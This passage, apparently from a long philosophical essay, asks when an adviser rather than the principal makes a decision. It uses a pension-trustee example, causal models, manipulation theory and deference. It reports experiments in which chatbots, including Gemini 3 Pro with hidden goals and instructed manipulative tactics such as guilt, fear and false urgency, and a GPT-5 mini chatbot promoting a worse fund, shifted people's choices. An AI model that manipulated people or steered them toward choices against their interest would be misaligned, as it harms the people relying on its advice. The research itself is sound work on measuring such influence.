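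They tested this in a simulator that let them set how much the clinician trusts the AI. At each level of trust, they took 100 simulated patients whose treatment failed and picked out single decisions that, if changed, would have been at least 80% likely to save the patient. Even at a trust level of 0.6, the effect through the clinician was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI decisions they picked out. This effect fell as trust rose and reached zero for a clinician who always follows the AI, while the path-specific measure stayed above zero even then. When they deliberately used a wrong ranking in another simulation, the estimates became much less accurate, although the sepsis results changed little under five other rankings.

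In the model, when a clinician trusts an AI fully and never overrides it, the AI's whole effect bypasses the clinician. Similarly, if a fund's records of many sales showed a very small effect through the trustee, that would suggest she had stopped contributing. But the model needs a good simulation of what each party would have done, and such simulations exist for few trustees.

### How finely an adviser can steer

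The size of an effect doesn't measure how much control its cause gives. A radio's on/off switch and tuning dial both make a difference to what we hear, but only the dial selects among many stations. The philosopher James Woodward calls a cause *specific* to the extent that it has many settings that produce different results, ideally one result for each setting. In a standard example from biology, changing the DNA sequence changes which RNA molecule a cell makes, whereas many other things in the cell affect only whether it makes any. Specificity is close to Lewis's idea of influence, but comes in degrees.

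Specificity can be measured in bits. Suppose an adviser can send four letters, recommending that the fund keep the building, sell it, sell half of it or lease it, and sends each equally often. If a trustee follows whichever letter arrives, the adviser can produce four different results, which amounts to 2 bits of control. If she sells whenever a letter arrives, whatever it recommends, the adviser controls only whether she sells.

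The count is only informative if the building stays the same. The trustee in case A also does different things after different letters, which was the difficulty with Lewis's influence, but this is because a good survey varies with the building. If we hold the frame's condition fixed and vary only what the adviser writes, the trustee's second engineer limits the adviser's control. When the frame is sound, the engineer finds nothing wrong and the trustee keeps the building whichever letter arrives, so the adviser has no control. When it is corroded, the adviser can still prevent the sale by not mentioning the corrosion, which gives at most 1 bit. In case B the adviser has the full 2 bits for every building. Specificity with the facts held fixed therefore separates case A from case B. It also separates A from C, because it depends on how the trustee treats the letters and not on what she would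 have done without any.

### Experiments that vary one route

The troublesome assumptions concern mixtures of situations that never occur, so an experimenter can try to split the advice itself into findings and a recommendation. Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson proposed this, and others now call the results *separable* effects. The fund would send some trustees only the findings, some only the recommendation, some both and some neither. Suppose the findings affect the sale only through a trustee's judgment, and the recommendation affects it only by bypassing that judgment. Trustees like the first one would then sell 46% of the time with the findings alone and 42% with the recommendation alone, which is 24 and 20 points more than the 22% with no advice. This is a strong assumption, because a trustee who receives only the word "sell" may reasonably infer that the surveyor found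 something, and then the recommendation changes her judgment too.

Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with nearly this structure in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They showed 290 people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a given theme was present. The first group had no help. The second got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was correct 70% of the time, and the third got the recommendation with an explanation. The fourth could explore the evidence and alternative readings but got no recommendation, and the fifth could explore them and also got the recommendation.

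The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, but they differed in how much evidence people wanted before answering yes. Benk and Miller measured this as c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. The lower c is, the more readily the person says yes. Compared with no help, c was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation, by 0.34 with a recommendation and explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and the chance to explore. With exploration alone it was lower by 0.09, which could be chance. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 could also be chance, because it is less than twice the standard error of 0.06 on each figure. These results therefore don't show that exploring the evidence is better than getting a recommendation.

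The experiment complicates the three-arrow diagram. A recommendation can lead a trustee to call a building unsound on weaker evidence without giving her any information about its frame. An investigator would count the resulting sales as effects that passed through her judgment, along with sales caused by real corrosion. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on c. Expertise may therefore not be much protection, though none of the participants was a professional doing their own job.

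*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a larger effect from an experiment that held evidence and recommendation fixed and changed only how an AI presented them. The researchers asked 240 Americans with some experience of the stock market to rank three anonymous drug companies as investments. They chose real companies for which any of the six possible orders was defensible. Each person then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the six orders, and ranked the companies again. The researchers assigned the chatbot's order by rotation, regardless of what the person believed or needed.

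The chatbot always followed the same six argument steps and could use only facts that the person could also see. It had to remind people that the decision was theirs, and it could not ask them to change their ranking. For half the participants, it matched its manner to their personality, for example by being chattier with extraverts. Independently, for half of them, it tied every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, income or household, and appealed to their stated values. This made four groups of 60.

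When the chatbot used facts about participants' lives, 71 of 120 changed their ranking (59.2%), against 42 of 120 (35.0%) when it did not. They also moved further towards the order the chatbot argued for, with about double the odds of a larger move (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching their personality raised the share who changed from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. To check that the evidence was the same, the researchers had two other AI models rate all the transcripts. By both models' ratings, the chatbot used an equivalent share of the available facts with and without each kind of personalisation.

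The person's circumstances can't have been the reason for the order that the chatbot recommended, because the researchers rotated the six orders and the chatbot would have found a link between the same person's life and any of them. This undermines the defence that the chatbot was helping people to judge by relating the evidence to their lives. Such help is possible in principle, since evidence about a company may well matter differently to a person near retirement and a person of twenty-five. In Woodward's terms, the researchers intervened on a variable with six values, and personal facts strengthened its effect. People who started further from the chatbot's order tended to rate it as less right (a correlation of −0.23), yet they moved further towards it, partly because they had further to go. Personalisation did not detectably change how people rated the chatbot.

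The effect may not carry over to other decisions. Nobody invested real money, and each conversation lasted at most ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues also mention larger studies of persuasion in which evidence, and the way developers had trained and instructed the AI, mattered more than personalisation. Because the chatbot mentioned income, household, age and values together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It also had no group that ranked the companies twice without talking to a chatbot. In the group with no personalisation of either kind, 26.7% changed their ranking, but some of them might have done so just from looking at the figures again. The experiment therefore measures what personalisation added to the advice, but not how much the advice itself changed people's rankings.

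## Which routes leave the decision with the principal?

To settle whether the trustee decided, an investigator has to know which route the advice took and which routes count as leaving the decision with the trustee. Thomas Hobbes gave an early answer to the second question in *Leviathan* (1651), where he separated counsel from command. He thought people confuse the two because the words "do this" can express either. Someone who commands gives no reason except wanting the thing done, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the benefit to the listener. A person can be obliged to obey a command, for example after promising to obey, but nobody is obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the listener. If the listener promises in advance to follow the counsel, Hobbes adds, it becomes a command.

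A letter that reads "sell the building" could be either. In case A the trustee treats it as counsel and examines the reasons. In case B the adviser may have written the same letter, but she obeys it as if it were a command. (Hobbes's reason why nobody owes obedience to counsel fits a trustee badly, since the pensioners would bear most of the harm of a bad decision. That may give her a duty to listen carefully, but it doesn't give the surveyor a right to her signature.)

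Hobbes also wrote that a good counsellor has no interest that conflicts with the listener's, sets out the consequences as plainly as the evidence allows, and avoids metaphors that stir up passion. He took vehement urging as a sign that the adviser wanted some private benefit. He thought the listener should hear each adviser alone, so as to interrupt and object, which is hard to do in an assembly.

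### Through reasoning or around it

The usual proposal today is similar. The decision stays with the principal if the advice affects it through the principal's reasoning, but not if the advice bypasses that reasoning. In case A the survey changes what the trustee believes about the steel, and that belief, together with the engineer's report and the accounts, leads her to sell. In case B the letter leads her to sign, and her beliefs about the building play no part. She fails the dependence test in both cases, but under this proposal only the decision in case A is hers. The decision in case C isn't hers either, because the proposal concerns what she actually did, not what she would have done alone.

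Working around someone's reasoning is hard to define exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several attempts. Taken strictly, the phrase covers subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but almost nothing that people ordinarily call manipulation. The target of a guilt trip, for instance, is still thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum suggest hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. That covers many tricks but leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice. Counting every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include dressing well for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

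Threats cause a different problem because they work through reasoning. As Forst puts it, pointing a gun at someone gives that person a reason. The encyclopedia has a milder case, from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient doesn't think the drug is the best course, but takes it for the sake of the relationship. The patient has reasoned well, but about a reason that, in Hobbes's distinction, comes from the doctor's will and not from what the drug would do. So "reasoning" in the proposal has to mean reasoning about the merits of the choice, not about what the adviser will do to someone who refuses.

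### Choosing which true facts to show

Suppose the surveyor finds corrosion in the frame, a worn-out lift, a tenant ready to sign a ten-year lease, and plans for a railway station next door. The surveyor wants a sale and reports only the corrosion and the lift. The trustee studies the report, reasons well and sells. She would have kept the building if she had known all four facts. The advice worked entirely through her reasoning, as the prosecutor's evidence did with the judge, but the judge, unlike the trustee, knew how the evidence had been chosen.

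Philosophers have argued over the related question of whether manipulation has to interfere with reason. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* against the common view that it does, which the paper calls the "Bypass or Subvert View". One example is a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. This does not bypass the voters' reason, because it depends on them inferring that the candidate is like them.

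A defender can reply that the politician subverts the voters' reason by preventing it from fulfilling its function. Gorin then asks what that function is. If it is to serve people's own aims and beliefs, an heir can manipulate a relative without subverting the relative's reason. The relative believes that life would be worthless if God did not exist. The heir, who wants the inheritance, presents the best arguments for atheism, and the relative reflects on them, accepts them and commits suicide. If the function is to respond to good reasons, a defender can say that the heir exploited a bad reason.

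Gorin answers that with two further examples. In the first, someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving the victim sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the second, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. In office she pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also correct. In both examples people do what they have good reason to do, for those reasons, but Gorin thinks they have still been manipulated. Hobbes made a similar point when he compared counsellors who have an interest in the outcome to a judge who takes a reward for a just sentence.

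Critics can dispute these examples, since the liar's plan was a good reason not to trust the liar, even if an accident later stopped the lie, and the voters lacked a fact that many of them would have cared about. Massimo Renzo's account, as the encyclopedia describes it, keeps a looser link with reason. Renzo holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that people either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Gorin's later account focuses on the manipulator, and defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages anyone's reasoning. *Interpersonal Manipulation* similarly defines it by the manipulator's grounds for choosing a means of influence. The surveyor would count as a manipulator on these accounts because the surveyor picked the corrosion and the lift to produce a sale.

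For the trustee, the best reply is to separate manipulation from taking over a decision. If an adviser gives her two years of sound advice in order to deceive her in the third, she has a serious complaint, but the decisions she made in those two years by examining sound arguments were still hers. For the four findings, the reply is instead to trace the route from what the surveyor found, not from what the surveyor wrote. Two of the findings never reached her, and they would have changed her choice. Forst counts sealing off the reasons available to another person as a way of exercising power.

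But an investigator can't just ask what the trustee would have done if she had known everything the surveyor knew. Every adviser has to choose what to mention, and leaving something out sometimes improves the listener's judgment. Breakey, in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader who believes a conclusion, argues for it honestly, and omits a true fact for fear that it would mislead. A surveyor might leave out an old newspaper article that praised the frame, knowing that the trustee gives newspapers too much weight. If she had read it, she would have kept a dangerous building, yet it is odd to say that the surveyor took the decision from her by not mentioning it. It matters whether she would consider the missing fact important once she understood how much weight it deserved, and whether she could have asked for it. The second condition is a good argument for Hobbes's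 private hearings.

### Trusting a competent adviser

A patient who believes a drug is the right one because a good doctor says so has not assessed the clinical trials. Most patients could not assess them, and would probably do worse if they tried. If *deference* (adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it) always gives the decision to the adviser, then many of people's most sensible decisions are not their own.

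Joseph Raz's theory of authority explains why deference can be rational. Raz holds that an authority's directive is a *pre-emptive reason*, which replaces at least some of the recipient's other reasons rather than being weighed along with them. Deferring makes sense when it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by judging for themselves, as traffic rules may do for drivers. Raz later extended the idea to experts, holding that people who want the benefit of expert advice have to let it replace their own assessment of the evidence.

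Suppose a surveyor is right about 95 buildings in 100, a trustee judging alone is right about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 32 buildings in 100. The surveyor will be right about 28 or 29 of those, and the trustee about 3 or 4. Unless the trustee can tell which buildings she is right about, overruling the surveyor will usually be a mistake.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the same idea to belief. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) sets out and criticises her thesis that someone who learns that an authority believes something should believe it too, and replace all their own reasons with this one. The article calls this a "Hobbesian approach", though it resembles Hobbes's account of command more than his account of counsel. The thesis is awkward for a trustee who has understood the engineer's drawings and concluded that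 the frame is unsound. If the surveyor agrees with her, she is supposed to set her own understanding aside and rely on the surveyor's word. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) rejects the thesis, arguing that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. The dispute continues in *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), which asks what duties towards experts would remain if the thesis were false.

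Stephen Darwall accepts that authorities create pre-emptive reasons but denies that expertise is enough to make someone an authority. His example is close to the trustee's situation. People have good reason to save for retirement, and someone might be wise to leave the matter entirely to a financial expert, but the expert gains no right to tell that person what to do. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall traces pre-emptive reasons to accountability: an authority can legitimately demand compliance and hold people to it. A client who ignores a financial adviser may be foolish but has not disobeyed anybody. Hobbes similarly held that counsel became binding only if the listener had promised to follow it.

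A defender of the proposal can say that sensible deference does work through reasoning about the adviser. Zagzebski allows that a patient should stop trusting a trusted doctor who suddenly prescribes thousands of pills a day. Case B doesn't specify what kind of deference the trustee's was. She may have compared the adviser's last forty recommendations with the results, and would have stopped at a ridiculous price. In that case she made a real decision, which was to rely on this adviser. If she would have signed anything, she hardly made even that decision.

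In both versions, though, the adviser was the one who judged that the building should be sold. Her good reasons for trusting the adviser are a defence if the fund's members accuse her of negligence, but they don't mean that she worked out whether to sell. Deference is therefore still replacement even when it is reasonable, as it often is.

### Reasons that work by accident

Advice can also give someone a good reason that causes their choice, but not because it is a good reason. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) discusses the best-known example, Donald Davidson's climber. A climber is holding another man on a rope, would like to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, although he never chose to let go. His belief and his wish caused the loosening and would also have justified it from his point of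 view, but he didn't do it intentionally.

The same thing could happen to the trustee. The survey convinces her that the frame is corroding, and she sees that accepting the buyer's offer, which is open on her screen, would rid the fund of the danger. The thought alarms her so much that her hand jerks and presses the accept button. The advice changed her belief, and that belief both gave her a good reason to sell and caused the sale, but she did not decide to sell.

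Davidson wrote that the causal chain must follow "the right sort of route", and thought it hopeless to specify which sort that was. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* Requiring the chain to follow the person's plan would rule out another standard example, in which a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. However, every real course of events departs from the plan in some detail, and most departures don't matter. Others hope that neuroscience will identify the normal route. Keil replies that nature contains no distinction between normal and deviant chains. He compares deviant chains with the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only because nobody wanted them.

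*On deviant causal chains* argues that no general criterion is needed. That may be enough for a pension fund, because trustees rarely sell buildings through involuntary movements. A more informative reply is that an intention guides a movement while it is under way, as well as setting it off. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) explains that many defenders of Davidson's general approach now hold this view. If the buyer had halved the price while the trustee was reaching for the button, a trustee who had decided to sell would have stopped, but one whose hand had jerked would have sold anyway. So whether the trustee decided depends partly on how her action would have responded to a change in the reasons.

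### How closely to look

The proposal also depends on how detailed the description of a route is. Gorin describes a doctor whose very ill ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that the doctor thinks would be futile. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and she refuses it. If the doctor had told her, equally truthfully, that 90% survive, she would still have demanded it.

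An investigator could describe this route as running through the patient's reasoning or around it, depending on the level of detail. In a rough description, the doctor gave her a true figure, she understood it, and she decided. In a more detailed one, the wording of the figure determined her choice. With enough further detail, the description would include only nerve cells firing, and nothing in it would look like reasoning.

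Doctors can't avoid the problem by choosing neutral words, since they have to put one of the figures first. Some people conclude that there is nothing wrong with choosing the one that works. The encyclopedia replies with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't help bumping into people, and who uses this as cover for an avoidable bump that pushes a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

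An investigator can decide how much detail the description needs by changing something the principal herself would regard as irrelevant and seeing whether her choice changes. The patient would agree that "90% survive" and "10% do not" describe the same risk, so if swapping them reverses her choice, the description has to include the wording. If she would have refused either way, the investigator can leave it out. The test works less well when it is unclear what the principal would regard as irrelevant. If the surveyor encloses a photograph of a collapsed office block, it might help the trustee grasp what "structural failure" means or just frighten her, and she may not know which.

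### Reversing the test

The jerking hand and the reworded risk both suggest asking how a choice responds to reasons. The test that case E defeated did this by varying the trustee's own assessment of the building. The reversed test varies the principal's aims or the facts instead, and lets the advice change with them if it would:

**The principal made the decision if and only if the choice would have changed to suit, had the principal's aims or the relevant facts been different.**

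Let a be the principal's aims and w the facts. Let C(a, w) be the choice the actual process would lead to, and F(a, w) the choice that would best fit those aims and facts. The principal passes the test if C and F agree over a reasonable range of values of a and w, not only the actual ones.

The idea comes from a debate about weapons that select their own targets. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. They call this the *tracking* condition. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it would respond to reasons in a wide enough range of circumstances.

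They also use Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which they explain with an adapted example. A viewer watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee when Federer is about to win. It starts to rain, and the BBC shows last year's final, which Federer also won. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is the champion. Federer does later win the real match. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

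Their other example is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly because the wolves usually stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, the trustee in case C sold a building that was worth selling, but her method would also have led her to sell a sound one.

Suppose the adviser is on commission and recommends selling every building. The trustee then passes in cases A and D and fails in B and C, just as she did when the test varied only her assessment, but now her aims count too. In case A, if the fund had needed a steady income more than safety from a large repair bill, she would have taken that into account. As with Halpern's definition, an investigator doesn't have to find out what she would have done alone.

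Case E, with its standby adviser, poses the same problem for this test as for the earlier one. Fischer and Ravizza avoid the problem by asking about the process that actually led to the action. Here that process was her own work on the accounts, which by itself would have led her to keep the building if it had been sound.

### An adviser who knows her aims

Suppose that instead of the adviser on commission, the trustee has one who knows exactly what she wants for the fund and is never wrong about buildings. She signs whatever the adviser sends. If the frame had been sound, or if she had cared more about rent, the adviser would have written "keep" and she would have kept the building. Her choice follows the facts and her aims perfectly, so she passes the reversed test without thinking about the building.

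| Case | Did she decide, under the dependence test? | Reversed test, adviser always recommends a sale | Reversed test, adviser always recommends what suits her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads, checks, changes her mind | No | Yes | Yes |
| B: signs unread, would have kept | No | No | Yes |
| C: signs unread, would have sold | Yes | No | Yes |
| D: works it out, would have sold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The trustee may even score higher on the reversed test by signing the adviser's recommendations unread. Suppose there are 100 variations on the fund's situation, and in 40 of them the best choice switches from selling to keeping. If she studied each one, she might notice 30 of the 40 switches. The adviser would notice all 40, so her decision would switch in every one of them if she simply signed.

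Buckareff discusses a case of Christopher Peacocke's that shows the problem. A neurophysiologist reads a person's intentions and decides to produce in that person exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The person's body does what the person intends, but John Bishop holds that its movements are still wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist always chooses to match the person's intentions. The trustee, who supplied only aims, contributed less than the person in Peacocke's case, who formed the intentions.

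People can still act through others. When the trustee instructs a lawyer to draw up a sale contract, the trustee sells the building even though the lawyer's intentions are also part of the chain. Philosophers disagree about which chains of this kind undermine a person's agency. But the lawyer carries out a choice the trustee has already made, whereas the perfect adviser makes the choice for her.

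Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they never claimed tracking was sufficient. They add a *tracing* condition, which requires that the outcome trace back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can properly answer for it. A drunk driver who was incapable of driving properly is still responsible for an accident because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. So a trustee who picks the perfect adviser, knowing how it works, is responsible for the sale. That seems right, but the person who tosses a coin is responsible for a result that nobody judged to be best, so the trustee's responsibility for the sale doesn't show that she made the judgment.

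The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons the system must follow. They might be its designers' or lawmakers' reasons, and they might be bad. To apply the condition to the trustee, one has to add that the reasons must be hers.

Even if the adviser always does what the principal would want, she may lose the chance to work out what she wants, because aims are often unsettled until someone has to choose. She might discover how much she minds evicting the tenants only when she compares the sale with a lease, and an adviser who acts on the aims she had that morning will never prompt that comparison. Pettit would add that if she can't stop an adviser who changes course, she now depends on the adviser's goodwill.

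The test improves if it also varies the advice while the building and her aims stay the same, which is how specificity separated case A from cases B and C. Combined with the reversed test, this classifies all four cases correctly with either adviser, because only a trustee who checks the advice or works the matter out would notice a wrong recommendation. But it makes ownership of the decision a matter of degree, because even a conscientious trustee will miss some errors that are hard to spot. A patient who sensibly follows a doctor will also fail the test. That result is correct because the doctor judged the treatment, but it doesn't mean the patient did anything wrong.

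### Measuring manipulation by its process

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that tries to measure manipulation, defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has transparent goals and offers facts, reasons and evidence that the person can scrutinise. The paper distinguishes *process harm*, which manipulation always causes, from *outcome harm*, which it causes only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. (The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes.) A trustee who resists an attempt to frighten her has therefore suffered process harm, though the dependence test would detect nothing.

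Nine studies tested the language model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Each person gave an initial view, then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards, and then gave a final view. The model always had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. For about a third of the participants, the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. For another third, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent misinformation. The remaining third read the cards, which also favoured one side.

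To measure the process, the researchers had another language model look for eight cues in the public policy conversations. The cues were appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on the person's own perception, making false promises, pressuring the person to conform, and creating false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when its instructions asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when they did not.

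One outcome the researchers measured was how many people who began on the opposite side switched to the side the model favoured. In the investment task, 65% switched when the model had instructions to manipulate, 62% when it had only the goal, and 35% with the cards. The researchers report such differences as odds ratios. For example, odds of 65 to 35 are about 3.4 times odds of 35 to 65. The table gives the odds ratios for switching, relative to the cards, with 95% confidence intervals.

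| Topic | Instructions asked for manipulative tactics | Instructions gave only the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Investment | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Health | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |

On public policy, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but it did not change significantly more minds. Explicit instructions to manipulate made people significantly more likely to change sides only on health. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings. The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. How often an adviser uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide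 to how many choices it changes, and Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately.

The figures are less informative about whether these people still made their own decisions. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" efficacy because it includes people whom the model convinced with good arguments. The eight cues also leave out the surveyor's trick of reporting only the facts that favour a sale. Everyone in the studies, including those who read the cards, saw one-sided information, so the comparison cannot show the effect of selecting facts. Under the researchers' definition, a model with a hidden goal does not persuade rationally even when it uses none of the cues, because rational persuasion requires transparent goals.

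The cues are hard to recognise. The language model that looked for them was correct on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with lay raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a small number of the hard examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the language model and −0.046 with the lay raters.

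## How can anyone know what the principal would have chosen?

The Google DeepMind researchers measured Gemini's influence against a set of cards that also favoured one side. They might have got different figures if they had used people who read nothing as the comparison. Every counterfactual test involves choosing a comparison, because "without the advice" can mean several situations.

### Without which advice?

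In case C the trustee signed without reading, but she would have sold anyway if left to herself, meaning if no letter had come. The case could also include three more facts. If the fund had not hired this adviser, it would have hired a broker who favours leasing the building. In six months the city will announce a new railway station next door. A trustee who had read the accounts herself for ten years would have noticed that the rent was about to rise.

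| What replaces the letter | What she does | Did she decide, under the dependence test? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes through the figures and sells | Yes |
| The same adviser writes "keep" | Files the letter unread and keeps the building | No |
| The broker writes "lease" | Signs the lease unread | No |
| Nothing, and she has six more months | Hears about the station and keeps the building | No |
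| Nothing, and she has never relied on advisers | Notices the coming rise in rent and keeps the building | No |

Each row answers a reasonable question. To find out whether the adviser cost them money, the fund's members would compare the sale with whatever the fund would have had instead, which may be the broker. If they fear that the adviser could have got a signature on anything, they would imagine the opposite letter. That comparison gives the same verdicts on the four original cases as the stricter test, so it also fails the trustee in case A, who would have kept the building if the survey had reported a sound frame. The row with six more months removes the letter but also adds time, so anyone who used it might blame the adviser for the buyer's deadline.

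Lewis's rule, which changes the past as little as possible, normally selects the first row. It selects the broker only if the fund would have turned to the broker without the letter. It never selects the last row because it holds her history fixed, so it misses the slow growth of reliance that Oberman's model describes. Suppose she has signed without reading for ten years and can no longer follow the accounts. If the post loses this letter, she telephones the adviser, asks what to do, and sells. She passes the test because she relies on the adviser so heavily that losing one letter makes no difference.

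The verdict also depends on how finely we describe the decision. Suppose the trustee in case C, working alone, would have sold a week later and asked for 2% more. The letter made no difference to whether she sold, but it did affect whether she sold now at this price, so she fails the test if we describe the decision that way. With a fine enough description, almost every advised decision depends on the advice, even the one in case D, if the letter led her to sign an hour earlier.

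The complaint is the best guide to how the decision should be described. If a member thinks the fund should have kept the building, the test applies to the decision to sell, and if a member thinks the price was too low, it applies to the choice of price. Both questions can be legitimate, and the test may show that the trustee decided to sell but the adviser decided the price.

### What a group without advice can show

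Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an online experiment that included a group without advice and a choice with a right answer. In it, 2,300 people set up a savings plan that paid out small amounts of real money. They first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to put into an index fund, and only then learned the fees of two providers whose funds followed the same index. One provider took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. The first is better for anyone who pays in 66 units or fewer and the second for anyone who pays in more, whatever the market does. The difference is easy to miss, since someone paying in 100 units has the equivalent of 91.2 units invested after fees with the better provider and 89.2 with the other.

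Some people chose between two funds alone. Others first exchanged messages with an adviser who promoted whichever fund the researchers had picked at random. The adviser was a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the same chatbot presented as belonging to the investor's bank, a lay person on commission, or a person on commission who reported working as a financial adviser. With every adviser except the first chatbot, investors knew that someone else's bonus depended on their choice.

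| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the first chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 points or lowered it by about 29, depending on which advice it gave. The gap between its two opposing recommendations was 53 points. Learning about the bank's bonus made no detectable difference.

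The comparison with no advice is the weaker of the two. Greubel and colleagues ran the groups on different days instead of randomly assigning people to get a chatbot, and the groups differed somewhat in age, region and occupation. Adjusting for such differences changed the two estimates only slightly, to 22 and 30 points. The 53-point figure does not have this weakness because they randomized which fund the chatbot promoted.

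### From groups to one person

We cannot tell from these percentages what any particular investor would have done alone. Suppose 30% of trustees sell without advice and 60% sell with it. The advice may have changed the minds of 30%, but the same figures fit very different populations.

| Kind of trustee | If advice never turns anyone away from selling | At the other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Sells with or without advice | 30% | 0% |
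| Sells only with advice | 30% | 60% |
| Sells only without advice | 0% | 30% |
| Keeps the building with or without advice | 40% | 10% |

In both columns 30% sell without advice and 60% sell with it. So the advice turned between 30% and 60% of trustees towards selling, and between half and all of those who sold on advice would otherwise have kept their buildings. In Dahl's notation, where p₁ is the chance of a sale with the advice and p₂ the chance without it, the share whom advice turned towards selling is at least

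p₁ − p₂,

which is Dahl's M, and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₂.

If advice never turns anyone away from selling, the figure is exactly 30%, and half of those who sold on advice would have sold anyway. That assumption is plausible for a letter that always recommends a sale, though a pushy letter can put people off. It is false for an honest survey, which will persuade some trustees to keep sound buildings they had meant to sell.

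The same calculation works for the fund experiment. When people chose alone, 36.3% picked the worse fund, and 65.6% picked it when the first chatbot promoted it. So the chatbot led between 29% and 64% of people to pick the worse fund when they would not have picked it alone. They make up between 45% and 97% of the people who picked it with the chatbot.

We can narrow this range by using what we know about people before they got advice. Among investors who had decided to pay in 67 units or more, only 12.3% chose the worse fund alone, but 51.6% did when the chatbot promoted it. At least 76% of those who made this mistake would therefore have avoided it alone. Among investors who had decided to pay in less, 71.9% chose the worse fund even without advice, and 84.2% with the chatbot promoting it. Here the chatbot changed the choice of only 15% to 33% of those who got it wrong. Putting the two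 groups back together lowers the upper limit from 97% to just under two thirds. (These ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen them.)

An investigator who knows only that an investor lost money on a chatbot's advice can say very little about what that investor would have done without it. An investigator who also knows the amount invested can say much more, but to be certain, the investor would have to belong to a group in which nobody would have chosen the worse fund without the advice.

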